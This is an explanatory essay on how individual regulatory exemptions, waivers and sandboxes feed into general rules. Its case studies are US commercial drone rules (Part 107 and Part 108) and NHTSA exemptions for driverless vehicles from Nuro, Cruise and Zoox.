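# How exemptions and waivers shape AI safety rules before the rules are written

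## Exemptions, waivers and sandboxes, and how they become rules

Regulators can often exempt a single company from a rule, usually with conditions attached. They write those conditions for one applicant, but later applicants may copy them, and regulators may eventually write them into a general rule. This matters for AI safety because agencies have been approving driverless vehicles, medical software and chatbots one at a time, in some cases before anyone had written a general standard for them.

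An older example comes from the 1970s, when the US Department of Energy held down the price of Alaskan oil and compensated producers with a subsidy. Sohio, a large distributor of that oil, used its lower costs to raise its gasoline sales outside Alaska by 25 percent. Its competitors asked the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals to abolish the subsidy. The office, which decided requests for relief from the department's rules, had no authority to do that, so it ordered Sohio to pay $14 million into a special Treasury account. Two months later the department dealt with the problem through a general rule. The legal scholar Peter Schuck described the case in *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984). According to *Dispensing Justice at DOE*, the Cato Institute's summary of his study, he thought the office had meant the order mainly to goad the department into acting. Unlike an exemption,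 the order was a burden to the firm that received it, but it too was a decision about one firm followed by a rule for all.

### The forms of permission

The terms "exemption", "waiver" and "sandbox" overlap, and agencies use the same word for different things. It helps to compare these permissions by who decides, what the applicant must show, and who else may comment beforehand.

An exemption frees a named applicant from a rule that still binds everyone else, usually on conditions and until a set date. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decides several hundred requests in an ordinary year. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, a petitioner must explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and either why safety would not suffer or how the operation would be at least as safe as one that follows the rule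 (an equivalence test). The FAA may publish a petition for public comment, typically for 20 days.

A waiver is permission, granted under a legal power, to depart from a rule. The FAA uses "waiver" when the regulation itself provides for one and "exemption" when it does not. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, instead uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorised the agency to excuse someone and "exemption" when that authority is only implied. By that definition an ordinary FAA exemption would seem to be a waiver, since a statute provides for it. Agencies also differ in whether they let the public comment on requests. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018) surveyed nine federal agencies and found that the truck-safety regulator could grant short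 waivers without public notice, while the transit regulator published its requests and took comments.

A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to take enforcement action against a described product or practice. It is weaker than a waiver because the rule still applies to the recipient. Agency officials decide whether to issue one, largely on the facts that the applicant gives them, and outsiders ordinarily have no say. Barron and Rakoff (2013) write in *In Defense of Big Waiver* that "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." But the practical difference can be small, since they cite a court's observation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, had rarely acted against anyone after sending such a letter.

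A pilot permit lets a company operate a new product on a limited scale for a limited time, for example in one part of a city. Pilot permits are the least standardised form. The issuing authority may be national or local, and the law behind the permit determines what the company must prove and whether anyone else gets a hearing.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The regulator picks the participants. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) advises regulators to ask applicants for a product that goes beyond what the market offers, a benefit to consumers or society, an identifiable regulatory barrier, and a test plan with success criteria and a strategy for limiting risk. It also urges wide consultation on the programme's design, which is different from inviting comment on each firm's admission. The OECD's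 *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* lists the role of civil society in AI sandboxes among the questions still open after a meeting of officials from seven countries in November 2025.

### Why agencies may decide case by case

The alternative to all of these is rulemaking, which creates a general rule through a public procedure. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes written comments and answers them in the final rule. American lawyers reserve the term "formal rulemaking" for a rare version with trial-like hearings. The broader meaning of "formal" that matters for exemptions covers any public procedure for making general rules, as opposed to a decision about one applicant.

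An American agency can make policy without issuing a general rule. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* A utility holding company needed the SEC's approval to reorganise. While successive plans were pending, its managers bought preferred stock that would have brought them more than 10 percent of the reorganised company's common stock. They had committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them profit. In 1943 the Court set the refusal aside because the SEC had relied on judge-made principles that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result on the basis of the statute and its own experience, and this time the Court upheld it.

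The Court rejected the managers' argument that the SEC could only write a general rule for future reorganisations. An agency may meet a problem that it could not have foreseen, or one too specialised and varied for any rule to capture. It may also lack the experience to turn a tentative judgment into a hard and fast rule. An official considering the first driverless car is in roughly this position. The Court therefore left the choice between a general rule and an individual order "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency." In the same passage, it advised agencies to fill gaps in a statute by rules "as much as possible", though this advice is less often remembered.

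Some scholars want to revive that advice. Lawson and Postell (2024) call the conventional reading of *Chenery* a serious overreading, and argue that lawmaking through individual decisions raises constitutional questions grave enough to justify a presumption against it. In an earlier working paper, Lawson and Postell (2023) used the justices' correspondence to argue that the Court had meant to qualify the principle, and that later law largely dropped those limits. They are challenging settled doctrine, though, and agencies still work under the broad reading.

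*Chenery* also does not apply outside the United States. In other countries, the authority has to come from local law, and the OECD recommends that legislatures provide it through experimentation clauses, which expressly allow temporary departures from existing rules.

### From first approval to general rule

The path starts with a rule written for an older technology. A standard that requires a steering wheel made sense while every car had a driver, but officials can't use it to judge a car that drives itself. A company with such a car can wait for a new standard or ask for relief from the old one, which is usually quicker.

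The first approval then has to replace the rule it lifts, and much of the replacement comes from the applicant. An FAA petitioner has to explain how its operation would match the level of safety the rule provides, so the petition already contains a rough draft of a substitute standard, which the agency can accept, tighten or reject.

Later applicants copy earlier exemptions, partly because it is easy. The FAA keeps a searchable database of past exemptions, so a newcomer who offers the terms of a successful petition can roughly predict the answer. Legal requirements also encourage agencies to repeat earlier terms. Nielson describes two federal appeals court cases in which the Federal Communications Commission needed to explain its special reasons when it granted a waiver, and to justify any difference in treatment when it refused one to a similar company. The Administrative Conference likewise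 advises agencies to treat similarly situated parties alike and to publish their reasons. This is sound advice about fairness, but it also makes it safest for an agency to give the second applicant the same terms as the first. Conditions that spread this way can become a de facto standard, a requirement that firms and officials treat as the norm although no general rule contains it.

Companies then design products and train staff to fit the terms, and investors back them on the assumption that the terms will last. Temporary permissions often continue. The federal regulator of hazardous materials told Nielson that it received over 1,800 waiver requests a year, almost half of them for renewal. Once companies and investors have committed enough money, changing the terms may become too expensive even when better ones are known, which economists call lock-in.

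The last step, ratification, is a general rule that adopts the terms of the individual approvals. In Recommendation 2017-7, adopted in December 2017, the Conference advises agencies that have approved a large number of similar waivers or exemptions to consider revising the regulation "accordingly". Nielson, whose research for the Conference lay behind the recommendation, goes further and would presume from a run of similar grants that the rule needs review. He reasons that if a prohibition no longer makes sense, changing it for everyone is better than continuing to excuse those who ask.

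The recommendation also advises agencies to consider inviting public comment earlier, before they set the standards for waivers and again before they approve one, and to announce how long each permission lasts. But this advice is qualified with "consider" and "to the extent practicable", and the Conference has no power to enforce it.

Exemptions do not always become rules. In Schuck's other oil cases, they took the place of a rule and may even have delayed one. During the 1979 gasoline shortage, the Department of Energy was still allocating fuel to filling stations according to their 1972 purchases, and it left the Office of Hearings and Appeals to correct the results station by station. The office's backlog grew from 926 cases in January to nearly 10,000 by September. Small refiners won relief under criteria that the office had developed case by case and, in Schuck's view, applied inconsistently.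 That relief may have reduced the pressure on Congress to settle a policy for small refiners.

### Learning before legislating, or bypassing the public

Schuck found several reasons, some more creditable than others, why an agency might prefer exceptions to rulemaking. A large, varied industry produces special cases that no drafter could anticipate, and an emergency leaves no time for a comment period. But an agency may also prefer exceptions when its rule-writing office cannot or will not make hard choices, or when officials want to keep a controversial decision out of view.

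One argument for sandboxes is that regulators should learn before they legislate, because a rule written too early locks in guesses that a supervised trial could have tested. The OECD gives an example from a testing pilot in Singapore, in which a chatbot that handled English queries safely leaked confidential information when testers prompted it in Mandarin. A drafting committee probably wouldn't have discovered this without testing. But such lessons may not reach the rules. The OECD concedes that turning sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has long experience with sandboxes.

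Barron and Rakoff defend "big waiver", a power to set aside the central provisions of a statute, which they distinguish from "little waiver", a limited power to deal with exceptional cases. Federal law on grain exports contains a little waiver, which lets the Secretary of Agriculture lift the inspection requirement in an emergency. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an education law, contains a big one, which the Obama administration used to replace core requirements with reforms that Congress had not contemplated. Barron and Rakoff argue that Congress will write detailed rules more readily if an agency can lift them once they become outdated. They add that a detailed rule remains useful after it is waived, as a standard for judging what replaces it, because an agency that must achieve something as effective as a specified scheme has clearer instructions than one that must only do something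 effective.

Barron and Rakoff write about statutes, and most technology exemptions concern an agency's own regulations, but their yardstick argument also applies to the equivalence test. That test needs a detailed rule to measure against, and for many AI products nobody has written one. They also admit that waivers can weaken accountability, because Congress can claim credit for a strict scheme it never expects to operate and leave the executive to take the blame for undoing it.

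The opposing argument is that the public gets involved too late. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking*, someone who wants a new rule may have to supply information on its costs and benefits to society, its burden on small businesses and its effects on the natural and social environment. In place of these items, the standard list for an exemption has only a general account of the public interest. If the exemption's terms later become the rule, the broader questions come up only after the main choices have been made in practice.

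Courts seldom review decisions of this kind because, as Nielson found, very few across the agencies are ever challenged. Judges can review permission that an agency grants in advance, but an opponent must first show an injury that gives it the right to sue. Nielson also discusses Richard Epstein, a critic of what he calls "government by waiver", who warns that an agency may overregulate because it can always relent, and so leave companies dependent on its favour. Schuck worries that officials who see one petitioner at a time learn that petitioner's problem very well, but that the rules that grow out of such cases tend to reflect a skewed picture of everyone else's. He wanted earlier notice to competitors, tighter limits on private contacts between officials and petitioners, and more outside participation in setting the criteria for relief.

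These arguments are partly compatible because they apply most strongly at different stages. The case for learning is strongest at the first approval, when nobody knows much and the scale is small. The complaint about bypassing is stronger later, as one company's conditions spread to others without anyone asking whether they were the right ones. A comment period at the end can still correct those conditions if the agency is willing to depart from its own approvals, but whether agencies do so is an empirical question.

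### A test for influence

A rule that resembles an earlier approval may owe nothing to it. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the condition appear in the first approval?
2. Did later approvals copy it?
3. Did it enter the general rule?
4. Did the rule-makers rely on the approvals, or did the approvals and the rule both draw on a common source?

The documents usually settle the first three. The fourth is harder to establish, because the official who writes an exemption and the colleague who drafts a rule may both draw on the same industry standard, older regulation or common sense. A shared requirement to test the brakes is weak evidence of a link, since almost anyone would have thought of it. An odd numerical limit that first appeared in one company's petition and has no other known origin is much stronger evidence. A statement by the rule-makers that they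 relied on experience under the exemptions is also strong evidence, although experience with a product can inform a rule without its drafters adopting the conditions attached to that product. If every approval carried a condition that the final rule dropped, that is evidence against a link. The order in the Sohio case preceded the rule by two months and, if Schuck is right, helped to provoke it. That is evidence that an individual decision affected when the department acted, but it does not establish that the order supplied the rule's content.

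## Commercial drones in the United States

The FAA has twice approved a new kind of drone flight for individual companies before writing a general rule for it. From 2014 it let businesses fly small drones under individual exemptions, most of which became unnecessary when a general rule, Part 107, took effect in 2016. It then used waivers and further exemptions to allow flights beyond the operator's sight. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule for those flights, Part 108, which was still not final on 3 December 2026.

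### The first exemptions and Part 107

Most aviation rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board. One requires aircraft over a congested area to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle, which is too high for filming a street scene. In section 333 of a 2012 aviation act, Congress told the Department of Transportation to decide whether certain drones could fly safely before it had written rules for drones, and whether they needed the usual airworthiness certificate.

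Film and television companies were among the first to request exemptions. Several filed petitions in the spring of 2014, and the FAA granted six of them that September, after about four months. It examined the early petitions one by one, but in April 2015 it began to issue "summary grants" to companies whose requests resembled ones it had already approved. By the time Part 107 took effect in August 2016, the FAA had granted more than 5,000 exemptions.

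The agency was writing the general rule, Part 107, during the same period. It proposed the rule for drones weighing less than 55 pounds in February 2015, five months after the first exemptions, and issued the final version in June 2016. The table compares the conditions in a typical 2015 exemption with Part 107 as first adopted.

| Condition | Typical section 333 exemption | Part 107 in 2016 | Result |
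|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 400 feet above the ground | 400 feet, or higher when close to a structure | Kept, slightly loosened |
| Speed | 87 knots (100 mph) | 87 knots (100 mph) | Kept |
| Line of sight | Drone must stay in sight | Drone must stay in sight | Kept |
| Daylight | No flight at night | No flight at night; lights required at twilight | Kept, with lights added |
| Observer | Required | Optional | Dropped |
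| Pilot's licence | Licence for manned aircraft | New remote pilot certificate, earned by a written test | Loosened |
| Distance from people | 500 feet from people not involved, with exceptions | No flight directly over people not involved | Loosened |

Four of the seven conditions survived more or less intact, but their origins suggest that the final rule did not simply ratify the exemptions. The FAA had advised hobbyists to keep model aircraft below 400 feet since 1981. Its 2015 proposal set the ceiling at 500 feet, and it returned to 400 only in the final rule. If the exemptions had served as the first draft, the proposal would presumably have set the ceiling at 400 feet. The 500-foot distance from people, which Part 107 abandoned, also predated the exemptions as a rule for manned aircraft.

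The FAA dropped the conditions that cost operators most. A company no longer had to pay a second person to watch the drone, or find someone with a licence to fly an aeroplane. The FAA had required the licence because it read section 333 as giving it no power to exempt pilots from holding one, more than because of any view about what a drone pilot needs to know.

The first round of exemptions is weak evidence that exemptions shape the final rule, because the FAA wrote both at nearly the same time and drew on the same older aviation rules. Thousands of companies were flying drones by the time the agency settled the final text. Their experience may have made it more willing to drop the observer and licence requirements, but the similarity between the exemptions and the rule can't establish that.

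### Waivers for night flight

Part 107 had its own waiver procedure for operations it did not otherwise allow. Ravich (2018) complained in *Grounding Innovation* that some of the most valuable uses of drones, including flights at night, over people and beyond the operator's sight, still required waivers. Most of the early waivers were for night flight.

A standard night waiver required an observer, training in nighttime visual illusions, and an anti-collision light visible for three miles. In January 2021 the FAA issued a rule that allowed night flight without a waiver. It kept the light, moved the training into the general requirements for pilots, and dropped the observer. The light is weak evidence that waiver conditions influenced the rule, since Part 107 already required the same light at twilight. The training is somewhat better evidence because the 2016 version of Part 107 did not require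 it, although pilots of manned aircraft had long been taught the same material.

The 2021 rule also allowed routine flights over people. For these flights, the FAA sorted drones into four categories, mainly by how badly each could injure someone it hit. This approach differed from judging each applicant's safety case, and the waivers seem to have contributed less to it.

### Flying out of sight

Package delivery and long power-line inspections are hardly practical if someone has to keep the drone in view. Companies that wanted to fly beyond visual line of sight could ask for a waiver under Part 107 or, for heavier drones and commercial delivery, an exemption. According to the FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), Congress replaced section 333 in 2018 with a similar power, section 44807. The FAA has used this power "extensively", and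 it also allows the agency to drop the requirement for a pilot certificate.

The FAA also ran pilot programmes that brought companies together with state and local governments. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations produced data for later safety requirements. The first programme, the Integration Pilot Program, led to BEYOND. Kansas took part in BEYOND, and its partners' permissions widened over time. In July 2022, according to the FAA, the electricity company Evergy received a statewide waiver to fly below 300 feet along its own transmission lines, in sparsely populated areas and uncontrolled airspace. In February 2023, another company received a nationwide waiver to inspect utilities without observers.

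BEYOND's first phase ended in 2025 with problems still unsolved (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). The second phase, announced in August 2026, covers flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. It has twice as many participants as the first (Quinn, 2026, *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*).

The most important approvals came in 2023. An advisory committee had recommended a general rule for these flights in March 2022, but the FAA turned first to exemptions. In May 2023 it published summaries of petitions from several companies, along with general questions about ideas it was considering "for use in future exemptions" (Federal Register, 2023). It asked whether operators could simply declare that their equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft met industry standards, whether it should approve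 shared traffic-management services separately from the operators who use them, and how close to a power line a drone must stay to count as "shielded" from other aircraft.

These questions concerned conditions for all petitioners, and the FAA asked them before deciding the individual petitions, much as the Administrative Conference had advised in 2017. But the FAA allowed only 20 days for comment, and it refused when the business aviation association NBAA (2023) and other aviation groups asked for more time.

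The first approval, in August, allowed Phoenix Air Unmanned to fly inspection and survey drones below 400 feet over certain roads and sparsely populated areas, and the FAA (2023) said it would use data from the flights to inform its rulemaking. UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, and uAvionix, which wanted to test detection technology, received their approvals on 6 September. Zipline, a delivery company, then got permission to fly without observers, partly because of a system that detects other aircraft by sound, according to FLYING Magazine's *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions*.

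The UPS decision shows that an applicant can supply much of the substitute standard. UPS already had an exemption that required its observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone. It proposed to replace the observers with a ground radar and to move its pilots to a centre in Kentucky, from which they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) records that UPS drafted line-by-line changes to the old conditions. UPS also described the pilot's display, on which an approaching aircraft turns yellow when it enters the alert area, and red, with a spoken warning, when it is likely to come too close. The pilot must then move the drone out of the way.

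UPS argued that once the FAA had approved the radar at its first site, in Florida, the company could repeat the process elsewhere through ordinary operational approvals "without the need for further exemptions". The FAA granted the petition with revised conditions.

### What reached the Part 108 proposal

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule that would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Operators would need a permit or, for more demanding operations, a certificate. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the requirements would also depend on the population density of the area below the drone, which the rule divides into five categories.

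The principle behind the 2023 exemptions, that electronic detection can replace human observers, is central to the proposal. There is also direct evidence that the FAA relied on earlier operations, which is stronger evidence than any similarity of wording. According to Aerospace America, the FAA noted in the draft that operators had successfully used radar, cameras and receivers for ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their position. The FAA expected "this same level of performance" to permit operations on a larger scale.

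The more specific terms have a mixed history. The FAA had approved traffic-management services together with the operators' exemptions, but in 2023 it asked whether to approve them separately. Its 2025 proposal departs from the exemptions by including a separate certification scheme for such services. UPS defined a safe distance from other aircraft as 250 feet vertically or 2,000 feet horizontally. Those figures match an industry standard that the FAA was already considering for all such flights, so if they become the norm under Part 108, it will probably not be because of UPS.

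UPS's pilots needed a remote pilot certificate and a medical certificate, but the proposal requires no individual pilot certificate and would move responsibility from the pilot to the organisation. The FAA reasoned that certification is "not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation" (quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, 2025), because the drones would mostly fly themselves.

On some points the proposal is stricter than existing permissions. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes an industry summit where operators compared the two. Utilities and pipeline companies already had approval to fly 100 to 200 feet above their infrastructure, but the draft would treat flights as shielded only within about 50 feet. Public safety agencies held nationwide waivers with no limit on the number of drones, while the proposed permits would limit both fleet size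 and area. The overwhelming majority of the operators said their current flights would have to stop. They had an obvious interest in saying so during a comment period, but the differences in distance are real.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a regulator copies its exemptions into the rule. But the approvals became a minimum for the summit's experts, who wanted the new rule to allow everyone at least as much as the FAA's case-by-case waivers do.

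Companies also have financial reasons to make that demand. Titan Protection and Consulting, a security company in Kansas, has a nationwide waiver to fly up to 50 feet above the ground or the tallest object on a property without any system for detecting other aircraft. Its president told Aerospace America that the company had spent over $1 million on backup generators for its operations centre, and that he hoped the rule would not require a detection system. Matternet, which makes the drones that UPS flies, said that adding a camera or radar could mean a major redesign. These are the early stages of lock-in, although nothing suggests that changing course is already too expensive.

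The FAA "anticipates" that operators will move to Part 108 when their exemptions expire and "a reasonable transition can occur". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), commenters complained that this gave waiver holders no clear path, and some asked the agency to let existing permissions continue. But DroneUp, a delivery company, opposed carrying waivers forward automatically, arguing that temporary measures are no substitute for a proper rule.

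### The section 927 waiver

In April 2026, while Part 108 was still unfinished, the FAA introduced another form of individual permission. Section 927 of the 2024 aviation act allows the agency to waive a regulation for a drone operation even if the regulation does not provide for waivers. This blurs the FAA's usual distinction between waivers and exemptions.

The FAA applies the same safety test to a section 927 waiver as to an exemption, and promises an identical analysis and similar conditions for both. But a waiver applicant does not have to show that the permission would benefit the public, and the FAA can decide without the public notice and comment that accompany an exemption.

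To qualify, an operation has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It has little effect on the public, such as a test on a closed site.
- It is valuable but rare, such as disaster relief.
- It is an "emerging use case", with new technology or a new type of flight.
- The waiver procedure itself would improve safety, for example by giving the operator more time to prepare.

The FAA gives a plausible example of the last ground, odd as it sounds. It advises companies to file for an exemption at least 120 days ahead, so a company hired for a concert could get its answer just before the event, with little time to train its crew. A quicker decision would leave more time for training.

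The third ground matters more for how rules develop. The FAA describes these uses as "often without precedent", and it will consider whether public comments would help or merely delay innovation, and whether the public could comment meaningfully without seeing trade secrets. This is reasonable for a short experiment, but unprecedented flights are also the most likely to set precedents, and other companies may adopt their conditions before the public sees them. The FAA can send an application back to the exemption route at any point, and the size of this risk depends largely on how often it does.

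One early use may be over the high seas. On its guidance page, last updated in June 2026, the FAA invites operators to discuss near-term approvals for flights more than 12 nautical miles from the United States. The agency has also begun to use AI to process ordinary Part 107 waivers with less labour. Applicants will welcome faster permissions, but these also reduce the pressure on the FAA to finish a general rule.

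### Part 108 at the end of 2026

The general rule has been late at every stage. Congress required a proposal by September 2024. The FAA sent a draft to the White House that year, but the Biden administration ended before publishing it, and the draft went back to the agency, as FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* recounts. President Trump ordered quick action in June 2025. The FAA missed the resulting deadline for a final rule, whether it fell on 1 February 2026, as DroneXL (2026) reports, or on 2 April, as DLA Piper calculated from the proposal's publication date.

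The main obstacle is the proposal's right-of-way rule, which did not come from the UPS exemption. The exemption required UPS's pilots to steer clear of other aircraft. Under the proposal, a manned aircraft that was not broadcasting its position would generally have to give way to a drone. The drone would still have to yield near airports where a manned aircraft was taking off or landing, in the busier classes of controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. The idea of giving drones priority went back to the 2022 advisory committee, which had recommended it in shielded areas, where manned aircraft seldom fly. At low altitudes elsewhere, the committee had recommended giving drones priority over manned aircraft that were not broadcasting their position.

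More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments addressed this change, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Many said it would confuse pilots. The FAA had considered requiring all manned aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast their position but decided against proposing it because of the cost. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days to ask about cheaper devices. A comment period can therefore put a term in doubt even after years of approvals, though this term was still only a proposal and few companies had built anything around it.

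The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the contents were not public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. Until the text is published, nobody outside the government can know which of the stricter terms survived the operators' objections.

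### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Drone companies have complained throughout that individual permission takes too long. Ravich called the early restrictions "tantamount to a de facto ban". Congress had told the FAA to integrate drones into American airspace by 30 September 2015, and Part 107 came almost a year later. He thought the delay favoured unscrupulous operators, who flew anyway, over those who waited. He wanted commercial drones allowed by default and careless flying punished afterwards. Ravich knew the process well and had reason to dislike it, having been general counsel of a drone company that obtained one of the first authorisations.

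The related complaint, that case-by-case approval favours large operators, is more convincing for the second round than for the first. Summary grants made a section 333 exemption fairly easy to copy. In the second round, UPS tested its radar in three phases with Raytheon, a large defence contractor, and equipped its control centre with three separate network connections, which few small companies could do. Titan's waiver shows that a smaller firm can succeed when its flights are simple enough, and separate approval of shared traffic services would let others use a system without proving it again. But the industry association AUVSI has a point that a patchwork of waivers limits how far operators can expand.

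Pilots make the opposite complaint, that permission has come before the safety evidence. When UPS applied, the FAA received 13 comments, most of them favourable. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that UPS had submitted its radar test results confidentially, so outsiders could not judge whether the new system was as safe as observers. The association of crop-spraying pilots, who also fly low, raised a similar objection. The FAA replied that it had reviewed all the material, including the proprietary data. That may have been enough for a sound decision, but the public could not check the equivalence test on which the exemption rested.

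The flight record does not settle the matter either. UPS told the FAA that it had completed more than 10,000 flights. Even if none had ended in an accident, that would show only that the accident rate was probably below about 3 in 10,000, by a common statistical rule of thumb. Collisions in the air should be far rarer than that. UPS had also flown its regular routes with observers, so those flights provide little evidence about radar. Zoldi's experts cite hundreds of thousands of flights over densely populated areas under current approvals, which is better evidence, but the operations differ in height, equipment and surroundings.

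In 2023, when the FAA was already considering the exemptions, it wrote that it had not determined an acceptable risk of collision between two drones. In 2026, after the FAA had reopened comments on Part 108, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and manned aircraft would communicate and avoid each other. The helicopter association VAI has warned that Part 108, unless revised, would create a risk of midair collisions.

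## Driverless vehicles without steering wheels in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has twice let a company put driverless vehicles without human controls into commercial use. Nuro received an exemption for a small delivery vehicle in 2020, and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, received one for a robotaxi in July 2026. General Motors asked for a similar exemption for its Cruise Origin but withdrew the request. NHTSA is now rewriting many of the standards that made these exemptions necessary, but it still has no standard for how well an automated system must drive.

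### Standards written for a driver

In the United States, carmakers self-certify, which means that a manufacturer declares that a model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it has doubts. (The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority must approve a model before anyone sells it.) A company generally may not sell a vehicle that fails any applicable standard, as NHTSA explained in *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*.

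Federal vehicle safety standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, while the states license drivers. The brake standard, No. 135, requires a pedal, so a robotaxi without one fails it even if the robotaxi stops in a shorter distance than an ordinary car.

A company with such a vehicle can apply for an exemption under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, which NHTSA administers through regulations known as Part 555. The statute offers four grounds, each with its own safety test:

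- **Economic hardship.** Compliance would cause substantial hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. This ground has no specific safety comparison, but only companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can use it.
- **A new safety feature.** The feature must be at least as safe as the standard it departs from.
- **A low-emission vehicle.** The exemption may lower the vehicle's safety, but not "unreasonably".
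- **Overall equivalence.** The whole vehicle must be at least as safe as one that meets all the standards.

A hardship exemption can last up to three years. Other exemptions can last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Before granting any exemption, NHTSA must let the public comment on the application and find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* says the time limit applies to production. A vehicle built under an exemption can stay on the road after the exemption expires, but it remains subject to the exemption's terms for the rest of its life. If the company applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

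### Nuro and the Cruise Origin

Nuro's vehicle carried goods and had no seats. Its top speed of 25 miles per hour made it a "low-speed vehicle", a class with its own short safety standard, number 500. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempted it from that standard's provisions on mirrors, the windshield and the rear-view camera. The agency granted the exemption on the grounds of low emissions and overall equivalence.

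Nuro's exemption was an easy case for the equivalence test because its vehicle carried no people. Mirrors serve no purpose without a driver, and a windshield mainly protects occupants. NHTSA still attached conditions, including reports on the vehicle's operation and outreach to the communities where it would drive.

The exemption seems to have had little effect on the general rule. Nuro built far fewer than the 5,000 vehicles the two-year exemption allowed, and in 2024 it shifted to licensing its driving software to other companies. In July 2026, six years after the first approval, NHTSA was reviewing Robomart's request for an exemption from standard 500 for a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board. The agency's list of standards to rewrite did not include standard 500 at that time.

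General Motors never got a decision on its petitions for vehicles without steering wheels. It first asked NHTSA in 2018 to exempt a modified Chevrolet Bolt, then replaced that plan with the Origin, a shuttle-like robotaxi designed by its Cruise subsidiary. Cruise petitioned for the Origin in February 2022, and NHTSA took comments that summer. The petition was still pending in October 2023, when a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, a converted Bolt, hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

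General Motors halted the Origin in July 2024, citing the lower cost of using an ordinary car and regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's unusual design. It withdrew the petition that autumn and stopped funding the robotaxi business in December. The accident, the expense and the wait for a decision on the petition all seem to have contributed. Missing pedals played no part in the accident, since the Bolt involved had them. In June 2025, CBT News reported that only one company had ever received a Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle.

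### Zoox certifies its own car

Zoox tried to do without an exemption for its robotaxi, an electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. The car has two rows of seats that face each other, and it can drive in either direction. In July 2022 the company announced that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a car instead of seeking an exemption.

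NHTSA demanded Zoox's evidence in September 2022 and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. In December 2024, after inspecting two of the cars, it reported "multiple apparent noncompliances". In its June 2025 application for an exemption, Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It acknowledged that NHTSA considered hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors to be required even in a car with no human driver.

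Zoox requested a different kind of exemption, under Section 30114(a), which lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research, demonstrations and a few other purposes by letter, without public comment. From 2016 through 2025, the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles this way, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It had historically limited these exemptions to imports because its regulations under the section covered only imported vehicles. In April 2025, NHTSA opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States.

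NHTSA had no regulations for these domestic exemptions when it granted Zoox's request on 4 August 2025. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that the statute took effect without them and that it could decide individual requests while it worked on a rule. *Chenery* gives American agencies this freedom. In this part of the programme, NHTSA deliberately made individual decisions before finishing the rule, which it was still drafting in July 2026.

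The exemption ended the inquiry without a final ruling on whether Zoox had broken the law. Zoox had to cover or remove every label that declared the cars compliant and accept 28 conditions, one of which is blacked out in the published letter. The company could not keep any fares. Its cars could drive only on approved roads in three areas, and not in heavy rain, fog or strong wind. Their top speed was limited to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 in the Las Vegas area. A trained remote assistant had to be ready at all times to stop each car. Zoox could run at most 50 cars at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency.

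Under the reporting conditions, Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury, and five to report a car stuck blocking a lane for more than two minutes. Every month it also had to list events such as unplanned shutdowns of the driving system, lost connections of more than 15 seconds, and very hard braking.

### The commercial exemption

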